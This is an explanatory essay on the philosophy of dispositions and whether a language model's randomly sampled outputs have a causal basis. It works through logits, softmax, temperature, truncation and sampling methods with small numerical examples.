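# Do the randomly sampled outputs of language models have a causal basis?

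## What is a causal basis, and how does a language model sample its output?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is disposed to break when struck, and salt to dissolve in water. Usually some other property of the thing accounts for the response, such as how the glass's molecules are bound together, and philosophers call that property the disposition's causal basis. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seems to have dispositions too, since it tends to give certain sorts of answers to a given question. But most of these programs use random numbers to help select words, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Does such a disposition have a causal basis, and if so, which part of the system is it?

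The topic involves three separate questions: what determines the probability of an output, what determines which output actually occurs, and whether any real chance lies between that probability and the actual output. An answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

### Dispositions and their bases

The fragility of a wine glass is a disposition. The stimulus, the condition that triggers the disposition, is a blow, and the manifestation, the response that shows it, is breaking. The glass is fragile the whole time it sits on a shelf, even if it never breaks. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), dispositions in general are persisting states that make their manifestations possible, whether or not those manifestations occur. This is also why philosophers find dispositions odd. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points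 out, size and shape can be measured, whereas fragility seems to concern only what would happen if the glass were struck.

The stimulus for fragility is hard to specify. A blow will break a fragile glass, but so might twisting or shaking. If someone packs the glass in foam and then hits the box, the glass survives, though most people would still call it fragile. The usual fix is to say that a fragile thing breaks when struck "under standard conditions", but this doesn't specify what those conditions are.

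The causal basis is the property that, together with the stimulus, brings about the manifestation. For the glass, it is something about the microstructure. For a live electrical wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, it is something like having free electrons. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test in 1997. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it has a property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the manifestation if the object met the stimulus and kept the property for long enough. The condition about keeping the property covers cases where the stimulus would remove it. For example, a live wire might be fitted with a device that makes it go dead the instant anything touches it. Nobody could ever get a current out of that wire, but it is live until it is touched, and Lewis's test gives that result.

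Philosophers disagree about whether the fragility and the microstructure are two properties or one property under two descriptions, and about whether every disposition has a causal basis. A bare disposition would be one with no causal basis distinct from itself, and the most popular proposed examples come from physics. An electron's charge is a disposition to attract and repel other particles, and physicists have found no parts inside the electron whose arrangement could account for it. Opponents of bare dispositions reply that a thing without parts can still have further properties, and that experiments which only measure how it reacts would never reveal them.

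Nearly all of this discussion is about things like the glass. Its fragility is, near enough, a surefire disposition, one that manifests every time its stimulus occurs: repeat exactly the same blow on an exact copy of the glass and the copy breaks too. The website Generative Science traces the word "sure-fire" to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in 1973, and contrasts the solubility of salt with the disposition of a radioactive nucleus to decay. The nucleus has a probabilistic disposition, one whose manifestation follows only with some chance, where chance means objective probability in the world and not somebody's degree of belief. (Philosophers who think that physical probabilities consist in such dispositions call them propensities.)

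A radium atom is the standard example. Suárez's *The Chances of Propensities* describes its half-life as a disposition that shows itself in a chance of one half of decaying within a certain period. More generally, the atom's chance of decaying within a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, where the constant $\lambda$ depends on the kind of atom. Of two radium atoms that are alike in every respect physicists know how to describe, one may decay this afternoon and the other centuries from now. Whether this difference is fundamentally a matter of chance depends on how one interprets quantum theory. On the orthodox interpretation, as a contributor to AskPhilosophers (a site where philosophers answer readers' questions) explains, the prior state of the world does not determine whether the atom decays. Under Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation, the prior state does determine this.

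The obvious candidate for the causal basis here is the structure of the nucleus, though Suárez notes that people contest this, since at the most fundamental level of physics there is nothing further down to serve as the basis. Even if the structure is the basis, it plays a different role from the basis in the glass. An atom that decayed and one that did not may have the same structure, so the structure cannot be sufficient for decay. At most it fixes the chance of decay, and the definition of a causal basis in *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) has a separate clause for this case. The Stanford encyclopedia quotes that definition but sets the probabilistic case aside, on the ground that the surefire one is difficult enough.

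### One step of sampling

It is natural to treat a language model's prompt as the stimulus and its output as the manifestation. Whether the model's disposition is more like the glass's or the atom's depends on how the model produces its output.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, and it produces its answer one token at a time. To get the next token, the software runs the text so far through the network in a forward pass. This is a long series of calculations using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the network condenses the text into a single list of a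 few thousand numbers, and how each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, called a logit. In the mathematics, at least, the text and the weights completely determine the logits, so nothing random has happened up to this point.

Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the" and, to keep the sums small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The network gives "mat" a logit of 2, "sofa" a logit of 1 and "roof" a logit of 0. Logits are not probabilities. They can be negative, they need not add up to anything in particular, and only the differences between them count: 12, 11 and 10 would come to the same thing. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax,

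$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before anything else happens to them. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.5 the logits become 4, 2 and 0, the gaps between them double, and the leading token pulls away.

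| Token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| roof | 0 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as squaring each probability in the temperature 1 column and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The weights, text and logits are the same in every column.

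These numbers are computed probabilities, which the software calculates from the logits and passes to the sampler, the routine that picks the token. The softmax calculation does not establish that 0.665 is also the chance that "mat" comes next, in the sense in which a radium atom has a chance of decaying. It may be, but that needs a separate argument.

The last column is a special case because the formula would require dividing by zero. By convention, temperature 0 instead means greedy decoding, which takes the token with the largest logit. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this in terms of probability, as putting all the probability on one token. Greedy decoding needs no random numbers. It also tends to produce flat text and repetitive loops, which is a large part of why chatbots do not normally use it.

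Sampling from the full vocabulary has the opposite problem, because every token keeps some probability above zero, including the tens of thousands that would make no sense. Together those might hold 3 percent of the total. Aboulalaâ calculates that over an answer of 500 tokens, it is then practically certain that at least one nonsensical token is drawn, and the model has to continue from it. So the software often truncates the list before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 in the example, "roof" drops out, and "mat" and "sofa" rise to 0.731 and 0.269. A fixed k doesn't suit every context, since some have one sensible continuation ("The capital of France is") and others have hundreds ("The story begins with"). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adapts to the context by keeping the smallest set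 of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The size of the set therefore varies with the shape of the distribution, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes.

The order of these operations also matters. Take the example at temperature 0.5 with p = 0.8. If the software applies the temperature first, "mat" has a probability of 0.867, which already exceeds 0.8, so every other candidate is removed and "mat" is certain to be chosen. If it truncates first, using the probabilities at temperature 1, "mat" and "sofa" both survive, and "sofa" has a probability of 0.119 after the temperature is applied. Aboulalaâ describes applying the temperature first as the usual convention.

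According to Aboulalaâ, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1, while DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95. The makers of closed chatbots do not disclose the settings of the finished products, and several recent models do not let users change the sampling parameters.

After truncation, the sampler draws one token. The software appends it to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. A run is one complete output produced this way from one prompt. Each token becomes part of the network's next input, so a single different draw early on changes all the later logits, and two runs that first differ at the fourth word may have little in common by the fortieth. Sampling also typically does not produce the greedy output. If ten steps in a row had the probabilities of the example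 at temperature 1, the probability of drawing the most likely token every time would be $0.665^{10}$, which is less than 2 percent.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the generation of a token as a causal model with two functions. The first, which depends on the network's architecture and weights, takes the text so far and returns a probability distribution over tokens. The second, the sampler, takes that distribution and some noise and returns a token. Nothing in the text or the weights influences the noise.

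### From random numbers to a token

The noise is normally pseudorandom. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a pseudorandom generator as a deterministic algorithm that turns a short, truly random string of bits into a much longer string that appears to be random. The short string is the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

A toy random number generator multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11. Dividing each by 16 gives numbers between 0 and 1: 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875. The seed 2 gives 0.8125, 0.25, 0.4375, 0.375 instead. This sequence repeats after sixteen numbers, so its pattern is easy to notice. The generators in real software have far longer cycles and pass demanding statistical tests, but they too apply fixed rules to a stored state. Unless someone fixes the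 seed, a service ordinarily starts each request from a different one, or from wherever its generator left off, which is why the answers vary.

There are two common ways of getting from such numbers to a token. Inverse-transform sampling uses a single number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. It places the three tokens end to end on a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and selects the token whose stretch contains the number. Here "mat" runs from 0 to 0.665, "sofa" from there to 0.910, and "roof" takes the rest. If a user asks for the next token after "The cat sat on the" four times at temperature 1, the seed 7 yields "mat", "mat", "mat", "sofa", and the seed 2 yields "sofa", "mat", "mat", "mat". The number falls in each stretch with a probability equal to the stretch's length, so the method selects each token with exactly its computed probability. The order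 of the tokens doesn't change these probabilities, but it does affect which token a particular number selects. With "roof" placed first, the toy generator's 0.0625 would have selected "roof" instead of "mat".

The Gumbel-max method uses a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. It adds noise to each scaled logit and picks the token with the largest total. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, which can be produced by taking a number $U$ evenly spread between 0 and 1 and computing $G = -\ln(-\ln U)$. If the generator supplies 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three tokens, the Gumbel values are 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19. At temperature 1, the totals are 2.37 for "mat", 3.25 for "sofa" and −0.19 for "roof", so the method picks "sofa". At temperature 0.5, with the same noise, the scaled logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the totals are 4.37, 4.25 and −0.19, so it picks "mat" by a small margin.

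It is not obvious that this reproduces the softmax, but it does, exactly, and the proof is short. Write $s_i$ for the scaled logit $z_i/T$ and $S$ for the sum of all the $e^{s_j}$. The probability that token $i$'s total comes out at or below some value $x$ is $\exp(-e^{s_i}e^{-x})$. For token $i$ to win with a total of $x$, its own total must land at $x$ and all the others must lie below. Multiplying those probabilities together and adding up over every possible $x$ gives

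$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_i}e^{-x}\exp\left(-S e^{-x}\right)dx = \int_0^\infty e^{s_i}e^{-Sy}\,dy = \frac{e^{s_i}}{S}$$

where the middle step substitutes $y = e^{-x}$. The result is the softmax probability of token $i$. In the long run, then, a user could not tell from the frequencies of the tokens which method a service has in place.

One practical reason to prefer Gumbel-max, which *FlashSampling* (2026) stresses, is that the software never has to compute the softmax. It only needs to find the largest total, which suits the parallel hardware that these models run on. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models for users, work this way. The version in *DiFR* multiplies the noise by the temperature instead of dividing the logits by it, which selects the same token. This makes greedy decoding easy to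 understand, because at temperature 0 the noise vanishes and the software picks the token with the largest logit.

The two methods also respond differently to small changes in the computed probabilities. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compared a sampler and a trainer, two programs that computed very slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one configuration, they chose different tokens 3.7 percent of the time under inverse-transform sampling and 1.6 percent of the time under Gumbel-max. Inverse-transform sampling places the tokens along a line, so a tiny change in one token's probability shifts the boundaries of every token after it, whereas under Gumbel-max a change in one logit moves only that token's total. A sampling set-up consists of the network, its decoding settings, its sampler and its source of noise. Two set-ups can therefore give every token the same probability and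 still differ in how the noise determines which token comes out.

A language model with the same weights and prompt can output "mat" in one run and "sofa" in the next. It is therefore unclear whether the weights and prompt cause the output, its probability, or only part of what is needed to produce either.

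## Does the causal basis thesis cover dispositions that manifest only with some probability?

Prior and colleagues argue for what they call the causal thesis, that every disposition has a causal basis, including dispositions that are "irreducibly probabilistic". On the orthodox interpretation of quantum theory, a radium atom's disposition to decay would be one of these. If the thesis is true, and a language model is disposed to output "mat" about two times in three, that disposition has a causal basis too. But their best-known argument is about a glass in a deterministic world, and most of the later discussion is also about that example.

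### The two clauses of the definition

Prior and colleagues define the basis of a surefire disposition as the property, or combination of properties, that together with the stimulus is a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. For a probabilistic disposition, the basis and the stimulus must together be "causally sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains part of what the surefire clause means: given the laws of nature, whenever a thing has the property and meets the stimulus, the manifestation has to follow. The same explanation works for the probabilistic clause if the chance takes the place of the manifestation. Let $B$ be the basis, $S$ the stimulus and $M$ the manifestation, and let the arrow stand for what the laws of nature guarantee:

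$$\text{Surefire:}\quad B \text{ and } S \Rightarrow M$$

$$\text{Probabilistic:}\quad B \text{ and } S \Rightarrow \text{chance}(M) = p$$

The arrow is the same in both lines, so the basis in the probabilistic clause also guarantees something without exception, namely a particular chance of the manifestation rather than the manifestation itself. If two atoms had the same structure but different chances of decaying, their structure could not be the basis of their disposition to decay.

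Radium provides an example of evidence for such a basis. A radium-226 nucleus has two more neutrons than a radium-224 nucleus. The half-life of radium-226 is about 1,600 years, while that of radium-224 is less than four days. Over a single day, a radium-224 atom has about a 17 percent chance of decaying, and a radium-226 atom has a chance of roughly one in 840,000. This small difference in structure goes with an enormous difference in the chance of decay for every atom of the two kinds, including those never observed to decay.

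The surefire clause is almost the special case where $p = 1$, but when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a chance of 1 is not a guarantee. For example, an atom can decay at any instant in a continuous stretch of time, so its chance of decaying at one exact instant is 0 and its chance of surviving that instant is 1. Yet it does decay at some instant. This problem doesn't arise for a model that picks from a finite vocabulary.

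### The argument for the thesis

Every possible world is either deterministic or indeterministic, so Prior and colleagues try to establish the thesis for each kind in turn. In the deterministic case, they take "the glass is fragile" to mean that if someone knocked the glass, it would break a moment later. This is true if the glass breaks in the closest possible worlds where someone knocks it, meaning those that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. Those worlds have the same laws, so they are deterministic too, and the laws and the earlier state of things settle whether the glass breaks. If the glass is fragile, they settle that it does, so something was sufficient to produce the breaking and the glass has a causal basis for its fragility.

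In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) points out that the last step does not follow from determinism. Prior and colleagues describe determinism as the view that sufficiently similar repetitions must have the same result. David Lewis defines it as the view that no two possible worlds can match exactly up to some time and then diverge unless a law is violated. Neither definition refers to causes. The laws could ensure that one kind of event always follows another without the earlier event producing the later one. To conclude that the breaking has a cause, Prior and colleagues need the separate principle that every event has a cause.

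This also affects the indeterministic case. McKitrick remarks that their discussion of it seems to concern worlds where some events have only probabilistic causes, not worlds where some events have no causes. If so, the argument would not apply to a disposition that might manifest spontaneously, in either a deterministic or an indeterministic world. McKitrick allows that the omission may not be very serious, since a thesis that held wherever events have causes would still be worth having.

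The argument about the glass can't be directly repeated for a chancy world, because it assumes that the laws settle either that the glass breaks or that it doesn't. For an atom that may or may not decay, the laws settle neither, and an atom that fails to decay in the next hour was still disposed to decay with a certain chance. A parallel argument would need the premise that exactly similar situations give an outcome the same chance. If an atom has a 17 percent chance of decaying within a day, then by this premise anything exactly like it in exactly the same surroundings would also have a 17 percent chance. The whole situation is therefore sufficient for the chance. After we remove whatever makes no difference, such as the colour of the laboratory walls, the basis and the stimulus remain. This argument seems reasonable, but it has the same gap that McKitrick finds in the deterministic one,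 because the premise about similar situations isn't about causes either.

McKitrick considers another problem more serious. Even if the breaking has a sufficient cause, that cause need not be a property of the glass. In an example from Lewis, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a nearby person who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, and the breaking would have causes, but most people wouldn't call the dish fragile, because so much of what breaks it is outside the dish.

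This doubt does apply to things that people build. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a filter that replaces one answer in ten with a refusal. The chatbot then has a one in ten chance of refusing, but nothing in the network determines that chance. Spontaneous events, by contrast, are hardly a worry for an ordinary computer, because engineers can trace what leads the hardware to produce each number.

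The Stanford encyclopedia also cites Gabriele Contessa's criticism of the 1982 definition, in a paper on whether extrinsic dispositions need extrinsic causal bases. An extrinsic disposition is one that a thing can gain or lose without changing internally. McKitrick's example is vulnerability, which a thing loses when someone builds a fortress around it. Defenders can reply that the definition refers only to a property or combination of properties and doesn't require these to be internal. Prior and colleagues claim to have argued only that the basis exists, not that it is intrinsic.

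### What it takes to be sufficient for a chance

Suppose the computed probability of 0.665 for "mat" is also its chance. Then if someone entered the prompt, "mat" would have a chance of 0.665, and this prediction remains correct even if the model goes on to output "sofa". The prediction that the model would output "mat" is too strong, because nothing rules out "sofa".

Lewis's test for dispositions must therefore be changed to handle chancy cases, where the manifestation may not occur. The test could require that the property and the stimulus would give the manifestation a certain chance, as Prior and colleagues do. Or it could require that the property would be among the manifestation's causes if the manifestation did occur. The second option is closer to how McKitrick uses the term "causal basis", since she defines it as a property that is causally efficacious for the manifestation and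 doesn't mention sufficiency.

These two options can give different results, because a property can be the basis of an outcome's chance without being a cause of the outcome. If someone loads a coin so that its chance of landing heads drops from a half to a third, the loading helps to fix that chance, so it belongs to the basis under the 1982 definition. But if the coin then lands heads, it would be odd to say that it did so because of the loading, which made heads less likely. Similarly, a developer might train a model to avoid the word "roof". The changed weights help to fix the small chance that "roof" still has, but they seem a poor candidate for the cause of the word when it does appear.

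The word "causally" in the probabilistic clause raises a different difficulty. A blow causes a glass to break by starting a physical process that ends in the breaking. It's less clear that anything causes a chance. An atom's chance of decaying in the next day isn't an event. The atom has that chance for as long as its nucleus has a certain structure, and no process leads from the structure to the chance.

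On the other hand, people often seem to cause changes in chances. Someone who glues a lead weight inside a die, for example, can make a six more likely. The person directly causes a change in the die, and the new chance comes with that change, given the laws of nature. Similarly, someone who adds a brick to a pile of ten causes the pile to contain an odd number of bricks, but the eleventh brick does not produce the oddness through any further process. On this view, a basis fixes a chance without causing it. The definition leaves some room for this view, since Prior and colleagues use "causally operative" only in the surefire clause.

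According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Noncausal Dispositions* (Nolan 2015) suggests that the link between a disposition's stimulus and its manifestation need not be causal, and criticises the definition for presupposing that it is. A familiar example of a non-causal link (whether or not it involves a disposition) is that a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies. This happens at once, however far away she is, and no signal has to reach her.

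A defender of the 1982 definition could remove the word "causally" and require only that the basis and stimulus be sufficient given the laws of nature. This would handle both Nolan's point and the difficulty about chances, but too many properties might then qualify. For example, every kind of nucleus has its own exact mass, so the mass of a radium-224 nucleus is enough, given the laws, to guarantee its chance of decay. Yet the mass might be only a sign of the structure responsible for that chance. To exclude mere signs, the defender has to add that the chance would change if the basis were different and everything else stayed the same.

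That condition is hard to test on a nucleus, because nobody can change its mass without changing its other properties. It is much easier to test on software, because a programmer can raise the logit of "mat" by 1, leave the other logits as they were, and calculate or measure how the frequencies change. So although Nolan's doubt applies to artefacts as much as to atoms, it poses little problem for software. It is still a reason to be careful about which numbers count as effects. A computed probability is a number that earlier steps of the program cause the hardware to store in memory. The chance of a token, if there is one, can't be that number, since Gumbel-max sampling picks tokens without computing it.

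We can also explain "disposed to some degree" without using chances. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case specifies everything causally relevant to the response.

The toy generator from the earlier example has sixteen seeds, each of which gives a different first number. With inverse-transform sampling at temperature 1, eleven seeds produce "mat" as the first token, four produce "sofa" and one produces "roof". These proportions are 0.688, 0.250 and 0.063, as close to the probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 as sixteen seeds allow. Someone who describes the set-up this way needs only the surefire clause, applied to one seed at a time.

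An objection in the encyclopedia is that for most real things there are infinitely many possible scenarios, and it's hard to find a non-arbitrary way to compare the sizes of infinite sets. A generator with a finite number of seeds avoids this problem, though we still have to assume that each seed should count equally. The proportion alone doesn't show that any single run has a 0.688 chance of starting with "mat".

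### Causes that never guarantee their effects

Both clauses of the definition rely on the idea that a basis and a stimulus can be sufficient for something. In *A Powerful Theory of Causation*, Anjum and Mumford (2010) deny that causes are ever sufficient in this sense. On their view, a cause tends towards its effect and often produces it, but never makes it necessary.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. A room contains a heater that can raise the temperature to 25 degrees in an hour and a refrigeration unit that can lower it to 10 degrees. With both on, the room might reach 15. When the heater runs alone, it produces the 25 degrees but doesn't guarantee them, because it could have done exactly the same thing with the refrigeration unit on, and the room might then have reached only 15.

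Anjum and Mumford's general argument has the same form. Suppose a dry match, oxygen and a strike together cause a flame. If there had also been a gust of wind, there might have been no flame, so the three conditions caused the flame without necessitating it. Anjum and Mumford argue that adding the absence of wind to the conditions doesn't solve the problem, because there's no reason to think the possible interferers are finite in number, and one more could always turn up however long the list is.

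The defender can then add a catch-all condition, "and nothing else", to the match, the oxygen and the strike. Anjum and Mumford think this begs the question. They propose that if one thing necessitates another, the second should still follow whatever is added to the first. Being human necessitates being mortal, for example, because no further fact about a person makes them immortal. The catch-all condition rules out adding anything, so this test can't be carried out.

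This answer isn't decisive. The test of adding something is fair when the description of the situation is incomplete, but nothing can be added to a complete description. "A match, oxygen, a strike, nothing else, and a gust of wind" is a contradiction, so it can't be a case in which the conditions held but no flame appeared. Whether the complete situation guarantees the flame depends on whether the laws are deterministic, which is a question for physics. Anjum and Mumford accept that the laws might be deterministic. They would then fall back on the claim that any individual causal process could still have failed if the background had been different, which a defender of the 1982 definition has no reason to deny.

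Their argument applies to chances as well as outcomes. The structure of a radium-224 nucleus gives it a 17 percent chance of decaying within a day, unless someone bombards it with neutrons during that day. A defender of the thesis has to reply, as before, that the stimulus includes the absence of interference.

Their view is more helpful on how a chancy outcome can have a cause. They distinguish producing an effect from guaranteeing it, so they can say that a property produced an outcome that had a chance of only one half. They treat a fair coin as having one disposition towards both heads and tails, rather than a separate one for each. This would explain why the chances always add up to 1, which would be a coincidence if there were two independent dispositions. The same reasoning suggests that a model has a single disposition to produce "mat", "sofa" and "roof" with particular chances. The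 softmax fits this well, since raising one token's logit lowers the probability of all the others.

Anjum and Mumford's doubt applies to artefacts, but only mildly. Mathematically, logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 always give "mat" a probability of 0.665, but an actual computer only tends to give that result, because the power can fail or a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Engineers handle this by specifying what a device does when it works properly. They can usually say in some detail what working properly involves for a chip, whereas nobody has managed to spell out the "standard conditions" for breaking a glass.

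### Bare chancy dispositions

More radically, some chancy dispositions may have no distinct basis at all. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, may be a better candidate than the usual example of radioactive decay. It decays after about two millionths of a second on average, and physicists have found no parts inside it, whereas a nucleus has parts, and the number of neutrons clearly affects its rate of decay.

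McKitrick argues that nothing in the concept of a disposition rules out bare dispositions, which have no distinct causal basis. She imagines that someone has a nearly complete list of a thing's properties, and that none of them, apart from the disposition itself, helps to cause a certain response. If the thing still responds that way every time the stimulus occurs, it would be natural to say that it is disposed to do so, even if this were inexplicable. In a chancy version, the thing might respond in 30 percent of a long series of trials. The case for a bare disposition would then be somewhat weaker, because some unnoticed difference between the trials could also produce a steady 30 percent.

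Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar have a more technical argument against bare dispositions, which McKitrick and the Stanford encyclopedia both discuss. It can be adapted to chances. Suppose a particle never hits a screen, but would have a 0.3 chance of producing a flash if it did. Then the actual world must be more similar to a world where the particle hits the screen and has a 0.3 chance of producing a flash than to one where it hits the screen and has a 0.6 chance. If the disposition is bare, no other property of the particle explains this greater similarity. Smith and Stoljar find it unacceptable that worlds could be similar without being similar in some further respect. McKitrick replies that bare dispositions don't commit anyone to such similarities. Even if they did, she thinks, a philosopher who accepts bare dispositions should have no trouble accepting bare similarity.

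Another argument for basic chancy dispositions comes from the theory of probabilistic laws. Maclean (2010) compares three accounts of such laws. On Lewis's account, the laws and chances belong to the best overall summary of everything that ever happens, including the future. An awkward consequence is that a future can have some chance of happening now even though, if it happened, the present chances would be different from what they are. On David Armstrong's account, a law is a relation between properties that holds in this world but might not have held. Maclean argues that both accounts fail for probabilistic laws and that dispositional essentialism, on which at least some properties are dispositional by nature, succeeds. On that account, a chance of decay, for example, is part of the nature of a property, and the law merely describes it.

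Dispositional essentialism does not quite refute the causal thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the 1982 definition leaves open whether a basis could itself be a disposition, and even whether a disposition could be its own basis. A defender could accept that a muon's disposition to decay is its own basis and still hold that every disposition has a basis. But the defender would have to give up the further claim by Prior and colleagues that the basis is always distinct from the disposition. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the stronger position that, necessarily, any physical object with a disposition has some intrinsic characteristic that accounts for it. On his view, even a muon must have such a characteristic.

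This dispute matters a great deal for fundamental physics but very little for machines, because we can show that a particular disposition is distinct from its basis without showing that all dispositions are. The encyclopedia reports wide agreement that at least some are. One argument for distinctness is that the same disposition can have different bases in different things. A plastic die and a spinner with six equal sectors each have a one in six chance of showing a six, but they have no relevant structure in common, so the disposition can't be identical to both structures. McKitrick objects that this doesn't show that every disposition is distinct from its basis, since a muon's might be an exception. But the argument still applies to the die, and to two programs that give "mat" the same probability by different methods.

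One component of a computer could still have a bare disposition. Some machines get their random numbers from a physical device, and if that device depends on quantum events, the chance of those events might have no further basis. Even then, the weights would help determine each token's chance.

### Chance or an overlooked condition

We can apply the probabilistic clause to a thing only if we know that its disposition is probabilistic. Jansen's *On Ascribing Dispositions* explains why this is hard to establish. If a thing meets all the conditions for a surefire disposition to manifest and doesn't respond, it lacks that disposition. A single failure can't show that a thing lacks a probabilistic disposition, and we learn nothing about the probability from a single success. Physicists have to observe a huge number of uranium atoms to find out how likely one is to decay.

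Even a reliable percentage may not reflect a probabilistic disposition. In one of Jansen's examples, some percentage of people can taste rat poison. This doesn't mean that each person has that probability of tasting it, because the same people taste it every time and the others never do. Similarly, aspirin fails to cure some percentage of headaches, even though the pills are all alike. If it works only in people who have the right chemical receptors, then it has a surefire disposition to cure headaches in those people, and the percentage only reflects how common they are. Jansen concludes that a disposition is genuinely probabilistic only if things with the same causally relevant properties behave differently even when all the necessary conditions are present.

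By this standard, an ordinary coin probably doesn't qualify, since how it lands depends on how fast it rises and spins. That makes it an imperfect model of probabilistic causation, although Anjum and Mumford need it only as a simple illustration.

It's harder to say whether a language model qualifies. Two runs with the same weights and prompt can produce different tokens, which makes the model look like the atom. But the runs also use different random numbers, which might play the role that the receptors play for aspirin. If the random numbers are among the conditions, the surefire clause applies, and the basis has to be sufficient for "mat" when the stimulus includes a particular set of numbers. If they aren't, only the probabilistic clause could apply, and the basis has to be sufficient for a chance of 0.665.

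## What fixes the probability of each output: the weights, the logits or the whole sampling set-up?

If the random numbers are not among the conditions, something about the system must be sufficient to give "mat" a probability of 0.665 after "The cat sat on the". The obvious candidates are the weights and the logits. The weights stay in storage between requests, but the model computes the logits for that text only after somebody enters it.

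### Weights and logits

This difference favours the weights. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it already has the microstructure that a blow would act on, and under Lewis's test the basis must likewise be a property that the object has when the stimulus arrives. The logits are more like the stresses that spread through the glass after the blow, because they arise between the stimulus and the manifestation. If the logits were the basis, a network would become disposed to output "mat" only once somebody had entered the prompt, which is like saying that a glass becomes fragile only when a hammer hits it.

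The logits are the nearest sufficient condition for the distribution, and the weights affect it only through them. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, "mat" has a probability of 0.665. If a programmer swapped in a network with completely different weights that gave the same three logits for this text, the probabilities would stay the same.

The logits aren't the basis, even though all of that is true. On the 1982 definition, the basis and the stimulus are together sufficient for the chance. The logits are sufficient without the stimulus, which here is the prompt, since the software could delete the prompt as soon as it had the logits and still draw the next token. Being close to the manifestation doesn't make something the basis either. The stresses in the glass are closer to the breaking than the microstructure is, but we don't call them the basis of its fragility.

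The logits do seem to be the basis of a different, very short-lived disposition. Once the forward pass has finished, the software would output "mat" with a probability of 0.665 if it received a random number. The stimulus is the random number, not the prompt, and the logits are already in place when it arrives.

Software could also be built to keep logits. Suppose a company stores the logits for its hundred most common prompts and looks them up instead of running the network. For those prompts, the stored table would be the basis of the output probabilities, and the weights would matter only because they were used to produce the table.

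The weights are a list of numbers, and they produce logits only when a program multiplies and adds them in the right order. From here on, "the weights" means the weights together with the program that carries out the forward pass.

### A probability that the machine reads

Under inverse-transform sampling, a language model's computed probability is a physical state that is both an effect and a cause. The chip stores a probability, such as 0.665, as a pattern of electric charge. The forward pass and the softmax cause that pattern, and the sampler then reads it to select a token. Coins and atoms are different because they don't store their probabilities, and nothing has to read a probability to produce the outcome. A coin's chance of landing heads, for example, depends on its shape and on how people toss it.

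We can see what kind of cause it is by imagining a fault. Suppose a stray particle changes the stored number for "mat" from 0.665 to 0.165 just before the sampler reads it. The sampler lays the tokens along the line as usual, so "mat" now runs from 0 to 0.165, "sofa" from 0.165 to 0.410, and "roof" from 0.410 to 1. Over many runs with this fault, "roof" would come out about 59 percent of the time, although its stored number is still 0.090.

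Changing one of the stored numbers alone changes the output frequencies, so the stored numbers influence the output. But a token's frequency can differ from its stored number, because the frequency also depends on what the sampler does with the other numbers. In Gumbel-max sampling, no probabilities are stored, and the scaled logits influence the frequencies instead.

The word "causally" in the 1982 definition is less mysterious here, because the weights and the prompt cause the stored numbers in the ordinary way, and those numbers, together with a particular sampler, determine how often each token is produced.

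### How the weights make a distribution wide or narrow

The weights settle more than which token is most probable. They also settle how far ahead it is, and researchers have found parts of the network that affect mainly this. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The three-token example has an entropy of 1.20 bits at temperature 1 and 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5.

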